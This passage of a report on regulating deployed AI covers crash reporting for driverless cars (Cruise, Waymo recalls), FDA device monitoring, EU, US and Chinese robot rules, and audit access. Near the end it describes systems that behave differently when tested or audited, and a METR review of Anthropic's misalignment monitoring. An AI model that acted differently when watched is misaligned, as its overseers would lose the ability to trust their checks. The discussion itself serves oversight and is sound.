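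The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash, even if only from a news story it hasn't checked. Reporting late or untruthfully can cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has files covering June 2025 to 15 May 2026. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for. If NHTSA withholds the version, outsiders can't check whether crashes became more common after an update.

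### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her, according to Cruise's filing with California's utilities regulator.

The taxi stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, as Fortune (2024) reports. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but here it added to her injuries.

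Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees also knew before the company met officials that day, according to findings by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published. The officials came from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the San Francisco mayor's office, among others.

Cruise's staff meant to show officials the full video without explaining it. The internet connection was poor, the video froze, and the staff did not describe the part that the officials had missed, according to Gizmodo. Fortune reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

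Cruise did mention the dragging in its later 30-day report to NHTSA, according to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024). But the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report.

Humanoid Liability lists the later costs: a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for reporting violations, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the woman. General Motors also cut Cruise's annual funding by $1 billion, so losing the licence and the regulators' trust probably hurt the company far more than the fines did.

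The recording worked, and Cruise had the video within hours, but regulators could see only what Cruise managed to show them over a bad connection. Cruise still maintained in its filing that it had proactively shared the full video. If the rules had required Cruise to hand over the file, the connection would not have mattered.

The best public account of those meetings also comes from a firm that Cruise hired, Quinn Emanuel. Smith points out that the firm's clients include General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise (2024) released the report while trying to settle with the utilities regulator, which had ordered the company to attach it to its motion.

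### Waymo and the school buses

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't cover a car that illegally drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars began doing this in September 2025, after a software update.

The update, released on 20 August and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The older feature had not caused this before the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also gives most of the dates below.

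| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring found a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on | 0 |
| October | Engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause | 9 to 39 |
| 30 October | Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed the fix in stages | 44 to 56 |
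| 2 December | Waymo decided to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall report | 79 |

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars, and none had to visit a garage. Every car had the fix 15 days before Waymo decided on a recall, so the recall mainly put the fault and its repair on the public record. Waymo could repair the cars this way because it owns them all and knows which software each one runs.

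Waymo's monitoring found the first known case within about a week of the update's wide release. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one car in September, and the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025). The district wrote that in one of them the car passed "while the student was still in the road". NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a case in Georgia.

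The district also reported five cases in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The fault caused no collisions.

Still, the cars kept running the faulty software for eight weeks after the first known case. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have removed much of the danger while engineers worked on a fix.

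In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars, and it was still developing the permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

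The response was fast, but the recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years before a car met the conditions that exposed it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a third recall, which followed in June 2026 because cars could enter motorway construction zones at speed. It covered 3,871 cars, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

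### Crash counts without mileage

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues argued that data collected for compliance often can't support safety comparisons between companies, and used automated driving as their example. The most obvious problem is that companies have to report crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate crash rates.

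Suppose two companies report the following. All the figures are hypothetical.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 7.5 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles on the same roads | 2.5 | 10 |

Company A has fewer crashes per mile than Company B, but it drives in quiet suburbs, where it crashes 20% more often than human drivers do. Company B drives only in a crowded city centre, where it crashes 25% less often than human drivers do. The published reports give only the number of crashes, which is lower for Company B.

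Even with mileage data, crash counts depend on whether the manufacturer learns of each crash. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. The problem is greatest for driver assistance systems, because private owners have most of the cars with these systems and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

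Lin and colleagues find a similar problem in California's disengagement reports, which record how often a test car's automated driving was interrupted. Companies choose their own routes and testing strategies, so a company that tests on difficult streets will tend to report more frequent disengagements than one that stays on easy streets. The DMV does not present the reports as a comparison of companies.

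Better comparisons exist, but they rely on the companies' data. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The calculation required Waymo's own mileage data, so an outsider, though more independent, couldn't have done it from public crash reports. Lin and colleagues recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can get access.

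Their paper is an argument and contains no new measurements. Its claim is also narrow, because they accept that crash reports are useful for finding failures. The Waymo recalls support that point, since one car in one flood was enough to show that something was wrong, even without a mileage figure. Mileage is essential, though, when a company claims its cars are safer than human drivers, or when a regulator wants to know whether an update made crashes more frequent.

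NHTSA plans a rule on assessing automated driving that would include ways to track safety outcomes, according to the regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB). If the rule leaves out mileage, the same problem will remain.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally authorises a medical device before sale, and the manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that often retrains its AI software must therefore either file many applications or leave the software out of date.

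A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, the FDA called for such plans in a January 2021 action plan and also expected manufacturers to monitor performance in real use.

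Take a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The FDA has authorised it for two brands of scanner, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add a third:

1. The manufacturer retrains the program using scans from the new brand.
2. It tests the new version on 500 scans with bleeding and 500 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data.
3. The new version must catch more than 90% of the bleeds with 95% confidence, and must meet a similar limit on false alarms.
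4. It must also do no more than two percentage points worse on the two older brands.
5. If it passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells users what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

Suppose the new version catches 470 of the 500 bleeds, or 94%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 92%, so the version passes that part of the test. If the test had included only 50 bleeds and the version had caught 47, the rate would also be 94%, but the lower end would be about 83% and the version would fail. The plan has to specify the size of the test as well as the pass mark. A change outside the plan, such as using the program on children, would need a new application.

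Few manufacturers have adopted these plans. The FDA authorised a record 168 AI devices in 2024, and manufacturers reported a plan for only 16.7% of them (about 28), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The paper suggests that manufacturers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Some may also not intend to change their software. With so few plans in use, there is little evidence yet on whether they make updates safer.

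### What is known about devices after approval

Monitoring matters more because approval often rests on limited evidence. Only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improve patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite for tools with a monitoring plan comes from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2024. The review examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 of the summaries contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

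The original finding is narrower. A prospective study follows a device's use from a planned starting point, whereas a surveillance plan could be as simple as a schedule for reviewing complaints. The review also relied on public summaries, which may omit careful monitoring or describe a study that the manufacturer never finishes. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can rarely tell how a device is monitored, but weaker evidence that the other 91% are not monitored.

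Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. The final share recalled will be higher, because the newest devices had been on sale for only a short time.

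Of the devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. Robots also combine the two, but the gap doesn't show that the AI in such devices is worse, since hardware can overheat or break. The most commonly reported problems concerned how people used the device.

Ren and colleagues also searched both the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but many of the faults seem to have come to light in other ways.

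*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much of the information in the FDA's database was missing or inaccurate, and that the reports left out the main risks of AI devices, such as training data that don't represent the patients. A program that misses 5% more tumours after a hospital changes its scanners may never be reported, because no doctor can tell from one patient that the rate has changed.

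AI devices also have fewer recalls and reported adverse events than other devices that reached the market by the same route, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. This may be because they are safer or because their failures are harder to notice. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper led by Google staff, that waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough for generative AI.

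### Comparing the two sectors

| | Automated cars | AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Check before release | No federal approval of the software | FDA authorisation for most devices |
| Who must report | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names | Manufacturers, while doctors may report voluntarily |
| What triggers a report | A crash with the system on | A death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions |
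| Usual deadline | Five days, or the middle of the next month | 30 days for manufacturers |
| Updates | The company releases them when it is ready | Significant changes need a new authorisation or an authorised plan |
| Time from release to recall | 104 days for school buses and about four years for floods | Median of 458 days |

Cars have faster reporting rules, but the last row doesn't clearly favor either cars or devices. It compares two recalls by one company with 43 recalls by many, and the flood fault took longer to emerge than most of the device faults. Waymo's advantage was how quickly it made repairs once it knew of a problem.

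Both systems respond best to a single dramatic event and are worse at detecting a small rise in ordinary errors. As with the hospital robots, detecting such a rise takes records from a whole fleet, which Waymo had and a hospital with one scanner lacks.

### What carries over to robots

A five-day reporting deadline would suit robots well. A regulator could require suppliers to report any collision with a person, any fall by a heavy robot, and any injury, even before they had confirmed the details. Given the Waymo case, it could also require reports of some violations that hurt nobody, such as a robot entering an isolation room. Each report should give the firmware version, the remote model and the instructions in force, and the regulator should be reluctant to let companies keep these secret.

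Suppliers could also copy Waymo's response to the flood. If a robot in the hypothetical hospital fleet tips over on a ramp, the supplier can mark every similar ramp as forbidden on the map that day and repair the software later. To do this, the supplier must be able to reach every robot. Waymo owns its fleet, but private owners may keep a robot offline or never install an update, and a supplier may not hear about an accident in a home.

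Change plans would also work for robots with a narrow job. A plan for the hospital fleet might allow a higher speed in empty corridors if the robot still stopped within half a metre in 1,000 staged tests. It could also cover a new remote model if the model passed a fixed set of recorded requests. The tests would have to be quick, since Google gave developers only 16 days before it shut down Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Nobody could list enough tests in advance for a humanoid that accepts any spoken request, so a plan would have to limit the robot to certain tasks.

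Robots in hospitals and homes also have fewer outside witnesses than cars do. Police officers, a school district and a television station all caught Waymo's cars passing buses. A robot that frightens a patient in a private room may leave no evidence except its own log and the patient's account.

The hardest thing to copy is the mile. Cars all drive on roads, so miles are a reasonable common measure, and the police already record how often human drivers crash. Robots do such different work that the choice of measure can decide which one looks safer. Suppose a delivery robot and a night-time cleaning robot have these hypothetical records:

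| | Delivery robots | Cleaning robots |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with people | 4 | 2 |
| Hours of work | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours near people | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Collisions per million hours | 40 | 20 |
| Collisions per million tasks | 10 | 40 |
| Collisions per million hours near people | 67 | 400 |

The cleaning robots have half the collision rate per hour of work but six times the rate per hour near people. The second figure would matter a great deal if the hospital decided to run them during the day. These rates are imprecise because there were only six collisions in total, but more data would not settle which measure to use.

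Injuries per hour near people and failed deliveries per task are probably the best rates to start with. Suppliers could report both for each type of robot and each software version, along with the total hours. They need to start recording these figures before the first accident, because nobody can work out afterwards how long a robot spent near people if the robot didn't log it.

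## Laws and market rules after sale: the European Union, the United States and China

A supplier's duty to record and report such figures depends on where it sells the robot. The European Union imposes the most detailed duties after sale, but the most useful ones may not apply to robots until August 2028. The United States mainly controls which new models can enter the market. China has started to register individual humanoids.

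### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system after sale. The provider must follow a written plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Such monitoring could reveal a slow rise in failed deliveries that no single accident would show. But the article sets no sample size, schedule or statistical test, so a provider that tested its figures after every delivery and one that looked at them once a quarter could both argue that they complied.

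Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system probably played a part, and no later than a final deadline counted from the day it learns of the incident.

| Serious incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
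| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The patient's broken wrist would probably count as serious harm to health. Because the fleet gets new firmware every 14 days, the version running on the robot when it hit her may be replaced before the report is due. Under Article 73, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has told the authorities. It is unclear whether this would stop a scheduled update, so a careful supplier would keep copies of the old firmware and the model's instructions.

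Neither article applies to robots yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's logging duties, also postponed both articles. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to start six days later and now start on 2 December 2027.

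As with logging, robots will get their rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Parliament or the Council can block the European Commission's draft within two months. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act.

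The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk. For machinery, this mainly means learning systems that perform a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path. A supplier could argue that a remote model for turning spoken requests into tasks has no safety function, even though the route it selected took the robot through bay 4.

The amendment omits Article 26, which covers logs and also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents. It also omits Article 25, which requires companies that supply parts of the system, such as a remote model, to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the hospital and the robot supplier will have to put both requirements into their contracts.

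Some more general duties start sooner, under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, according to Certifico. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not meet the rules must correct it, and must inform national authorities immediately if the machine is dangerous. Where the risks justify it, the manufacturer must also test samples of machines on the market and keep a register of complaints. These duties would cover a robot that repeatedly hits people, but only if the manufacturer finds out about it.

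### Security updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must provide security updates, free in most cases, and keep each one available for at least ten years.

Manufacturers must also separate security updates from updates that change what the product does, where technically feasible. A hospital that wants to keep the version it tested could then install a Bluetooth security fix and postpone the new navigation policy until someone had repeated the tests.

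The duty to report security problems took effect first, on 11 September 2026. It applies when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, and for an incident, no later than a month after the fuller notice.

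The reporting duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher finds before any attacker does. SharkNinja would not have had to report the flaw in its vacuums' cloud service, since nobody has shown that an attacker used it. The separate duty to fix flaws without delay would have applied if it had been in force.

The Act treats the manufacturer's own cloud software as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. This definition is sensible for robots because it would include the server permissions at SharkNinja. It covers only software that the manufacturer developed or had developed under its responsibility, so it probably excludes a general-purpose model from a company such as Google.

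### When a change needs a new assessment

All three EU laws use the term "substantial modification" for a change large enough to require a new assessment, but they define it differently.

| Law | A change after sale is substantial if |
|---|---|
| AI Act | the first assessment did not foresee it, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements; or it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed |
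| Machinery Regulation | the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either new protective devices that require altering its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength |
| Cyber Resilience Act | it affects compliance with the security requirements, or alters the product's intended purpose |

The Machinery Regulation covers changes made "by physical or digital means", which includes software updates. If an update raises the delivery robot's top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 2.25 times the distance to stop with the same braking force. The change is substantial if the manufacturer had not planned for the higher speed and the robot needs a second laser scanner connected to its safety controls, but not if the existing scanner has enough range.

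If the supplier rewrote the sentence about when robots may enter a patient's bay and collisions doubled, the change would probably not count as substantial, however many people it hurt. The robot would need no new protective device and would be no less stable. The definition works better for an owner who rebuilds a press than for a supplier who edits text on a server. Most of the fleet's 26 firmware versions a year would probably also pass without a new assessment, particularly if the manufacturer described its updates in advance.

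The AI Act's test is broader, because any unforeseen change that affects compliance meets it. For systems that go on learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment, much like the FDA's change control plans. But the Commission is not required to carry over either the test or the exemption to machinery.

### The American listing of foreign-produced robots

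In the United States, almost every product that emits radio energy needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it. The FCC cannot authorise equipment on its Covered List, a list of national security risks. The list originally covered only specific companies, such as Huawei, but since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones.

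On 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", as announced in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A group of government agencies convened by the White House had sent it a determination the day before. The agencies were concerned that foreign robots could collect data for surveillance, that somebody could take control of them remotely, and that the country would depend on foreign supply. The FCC did not assess these risks itself and had no power to refuse, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, which also sets out the definition. A covered robot:

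- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software, on board or remote, that controls such things as navigation or data collection.

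A humanoid, a hospital delivery robot and most robot vacuums would meet all four conditions. The definition excludes medical devices, fixed industrial arms, connected cars, rail vehicles, drones and underwater vehicles.

A robot is foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the component rule does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products. The company's nationality is irrelevant, so robots that an American firm builds in Germany count as foreign-produced.

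The test covers where a robot is assembled and where its parts are made. This listing will not stop the sale of a robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American components, even if it runs firmware written abroad and gets its decisions from a foreign server. Other rules might still prevent the sale.

### Conditional approvals and earlier authorisations

A foreign producer can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which exempts a device or class of devices. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The applicant must list the country of origin of every component and of the firmware, name whoever is responsible for software updates, and submit a plan with dates for moving production to the United States. The department has no deadline for a decision, and Squire Patton Boggs found no right of appeal in the guidance. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a supply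 chain that relies heavily on China.

According to Conventus Law, approvals for robots have no end date, unlike those for consumer routers. The holder must disclose material changes and report every quarter on its manufacturing plan. The quarterly reports cover where the company builds its robots, and the published summaries of the process include no requirement to measure how the robots behave.

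Companies can still import and sell any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using it. An older foreign robot with known flaws can therefore stay on sale while its safer successor cannot enter the market. The FCC (2026) adds in its fact sheet that the listing does not affect purchases by the federal government. This is odd for a national security measure, though separate procurement rules may apply.

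American suppliers have duties concerning injuries under older, more general laws. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects in consumer products, normally within 24 hours of getting the information. Employers must report workers' deaths and hospital admissions to the workplace safety agency. A delivery robot sold to hospitals is probably not a consumer product, and a patient is not a worker, so the broken wrist in bay 4 might lead to no federal report. If a driverless taxi had hit the same woman, its operator would have had five days to report the injury.

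### Why existing robots needed a waiver

Because of an October 2025 rule change unrelated to robots, the listing would have cut existing robots off from security updates if the FCC had taken no further action.

The FCC lets manufacturers make certain "permissive changes" to authorised equipment without a new authorisation. Class I changes, which can include firmware and security updates, do not degrade the characteristics the FCC accepted and generally need no filing. Class II changes need a filing with test results. The 2025 rule barred both kinds of change for equipment on the Covered List. Once the FCC listed foreign robots as a category, robots it had authorised years earlier became covered equipment, and their makers could no longer lawfully patch them.

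The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, suspended this effect until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver covers software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers, including those that keep a device working. The FCC had listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025 but did not issue their waiver until 30 days later, so in the meantime the rules apparently barred even security patches.

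The firmware meant to block the UniBLEed attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid came out five weeks after the listing. Without the waiver, American owners of authorised robots could have had to choose between installing an illegal update and keeping a robot that a stranger could control over Bluetooth. The cloud part of the fix would presumably have been lawful even without the waiver, because it did not change the robot itself.

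The same distinction limits what the FCC can supervise, because its authorisation process exists to control radio equipment. A firmware update that does not affect the radio can double a robot's collisions and still be a Class I change, and a new remote model may not count as a change to the equipment at all.

The waiver does not cover new hardware, and nobody knows what will happen after 2028. A hospital that bought robots in autumn 2026 and kept them for eight years would need updates until 2034. The FCC can extend the waiver, as it did for drones and routers in May 2026, but the hospital would have to sign its contract before knowing whether the FCC will do so.

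### Changes since July

The FCC (2026) narrowed the entry for power inverters on 20 August, after the Department of War revised its determination. The FCC made no such change for robots and repeated that the July waiver covers them.

In October, Intel asked for an exemption because it feared that robots in its American chip factories would miss equipment updates (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). The FCC granted it a one-year waiver on 22 October to avoid disrupting chip production (Reuters, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). This appears to be the waiver that the law firm Wiley describes in *Covered List Roundup* as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot. Wiley expects more such waivers while the FCC works on permanent rules for older equipment. Intel is a large chipmaker and got its answer quickly,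 but a waiver could be harder to get for a group of hospitals that needs to replace a worn-out part its supplier no longer makes.

### China's identity code and security standard

China has begun giving each humanoid robot a 29-character code that stays with it from production to recycling. A standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology built the system, and more than 28,000 robots of 200 models have a code, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*.

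The code links to a record of the robot's manufacturer, model, serial number, hardware, level of AI capability and software training history. The record also covers the robot's maintenance, work locations, joint wear, battery decline and movement precision. Wear and precision are direct measurements of drift. If movement precision fell in hundreds of robots of one model after the same update, an analyst with access to the records could see it without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

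That depends on how often robots send data and who can read it, which The Next Web does not explain. The record contents it lists also omit the remote model and the instructions in force at a given moment, so the record might show which robot drove through bay 4 but not why it took that route. A central record of where thousands of robots work would also be valuable to a spy or a competitor.

It is unclear whether registration is compulsory. The Next Web calls the system an industrial standard without legal status, but also mentions obligations for manufacturers. It cites no law or penalty. The safest reading is that the state is promoting the register and many manufacturers have joined.

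China's security standard for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, is a recommended national standard, as the "T" indicates; mandatory ones are labelled "GB". It took effect on 1 October 2025 and covers the robot, the device that people use to operate it and the supplier's servers, according to VicOne's *From Perception to Action*. It calls for checks that an update is genuine and intact, and for a way to return to the previous version if the update fails. An annex describes five levels of protection, from basic control of interfaces to defences against attacks on a robot's perception, but these are for information only, so manufacturers don't have to reach any of them. A buyer can make the standard binding by writing it into a purchase contract.

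Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the ministry within two days of learning of them. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the American determination on robots cites Chinese disclosure law among its evidence. The worry is that the Chinese state could learn of a flaw and use it before owners can install a fix. The EU's 24-hour rule also requires makers to report unrepaired flaws to authorities, but only those that attackers are already using.

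### Excluding suppliers or supervising all of them

The case for exclusion is that a robot can pass every test and receive a hostile update from its supplier the next morning. A foreign government may be able to force the supplier to send one. Monitoring would come too late, because the hypothetical fleet's statistical test takes about six hours to detect a doubling of failed deliveries, while an update that drove 500 robots into people would injure them in seconds. A rule based on where a robot is made takes effect before the harm, and an official can apply it without finding the hidden flaw.

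There is some evidence that suppliers use this power. The American determination on power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, describes a foreign manufacturer that, after a commercial dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled inverters it had already sold. A government could order a manufacturer to do the same.

The best reply is that a robot's place of production is weak evidence of who controls it. The robot from Ohio with foreign firmware passes the test, while one built in Japan by a company that American courts can easily reach fails it. Squire Patton Boggs points out that the rule covers every foreign country, although the evidence behind it is mostly about China. It also cites a Reuters report that the government expects to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, which would correct part of this mismatch. The robots that the evidence came from can stay in use, and can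 stay on sale if the FCC had authorised them, but their updates are subject to a deadline.

Supervising all suppliers alike fits the recorded failures better than singling out suppliers by nationality. Researchers found serious flaws in products from the American companies SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics, as well as from China's Unitree. Remote models change without notice whatever the supplier's nationality, and moving a hospital ward causes the same drift in any robot. Duties such as those in Article 72 and the Cyber Resilience Act also cover robots already in use, which a ban on new models cannot do.

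Supervision depends on the supplier's honesty, because the supplier collects the telemetry, keeps most of the logs and decides what to report. A company ordered to hide something can send data that shows no problems for years. Fines will not deter it much if a government has threatened it with something worse, or if it has no property in the country that imposes them.

Supervision and exclusion therefore suit different dangers. Most of the evidence so far is about carelessness, undisclosed changes and drift, and supervision is clearly the better tool for those. Exclusion is easier to defend when the supplier is hostile and one bad update could kill people or shut down a power station. Even then, a rule based on who signs the updates and runs the servers would match the danger more closely than one based on the factory's location. Under such a rule, a foreign supplier could qualify by handing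 both tasks to a company under the jurisdiction of the buyer's courts, and an American supplier that left them to a contractor abroad would have to justify doing so.

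## Audits and access: what an outside inspector must be able to see

Even if local courts have power over the supplier's servers, the hospital still has to find out what happens on them. Someone independent of the supplier has to check, and what they can establish depends on their access. An audit right is a legal or contractual power to inspect a system, its records or its operator.

### Four levels of access

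An inspector of the hospital fleet might send requests to the system, read its logs, examine the models and records of updates, or visit the servers and watch the staff work.

| Access | A claim the inspector can verify | A claim the inspector cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | The remote model still picks the right ward for 300 recorded requests | The supplier deletes camera images after 30 days |
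| Reading logs | The robot that hit the patient in bay 4 was following a route from the remote model | No remote operator watched a camera feed without leaving an entry |
| Examining models and update records | The supplier repeated its braking tests before releasing the latest firmware | The robots and servers are running the files that the inspector examined |
| Inspecting servers and staff practices | An employee who tries to change the model's instructions needs a colleague's approval | The staff will still follow that rule next month |

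Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use a coarser scale. Researchers and users usually have "black-box" access, so they see only inputs and outputs. A company's own teams have "white-box" access to the internals. Hired auditors get something in between, and regulators get either that or white-box access. None of these groups sees everything, because users run into failures that never occur in controlled tests. For example, an inspector could examine the supplier's data centre without learning that the robots wake patients at night.

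More access also doesn't settle what counts as a pass. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that it was fair by a different measure, based on how well the scores matched actual reoffending in each group. A hospital and its supplier could disagree in the same way about a robot that stops two centimetres from a patient, so they should agree on what counts as a failure before the inspector arrives.

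### What requests alone can miss

Anyone with a robot can audit the remote model by sending it requests. This is the cheapest kind of audit and the hardest for a supplier to prevent, but it finds only the faults that those requests trigger. Suppose the supplier adds a line to the model's instructions that lets robots cut through patients' bays between two and four in the morning. An inspector who replays 300 daytime requests will get only correct answers, but would find the line within a minute by reading the instructions.

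If a fault affects one request in 10,000, testing 300 random requests has a 3% chance of revealing it. By the 3/n rule, raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. An inspector who can compare the files of two versions may find the cause without triggering the fault.

The system may also behave differently for the inspector. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised emissions tests and polluted less while a test was running. A robot supplier could likewise program its system to treat an auditor's account differently, and the auditor would need access to the software to find the code responsible.

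### Evidence that access changes conclusions

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies rather than robot makers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material Anthropic left out of the public one.

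The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict while trusting the monitoring too much.

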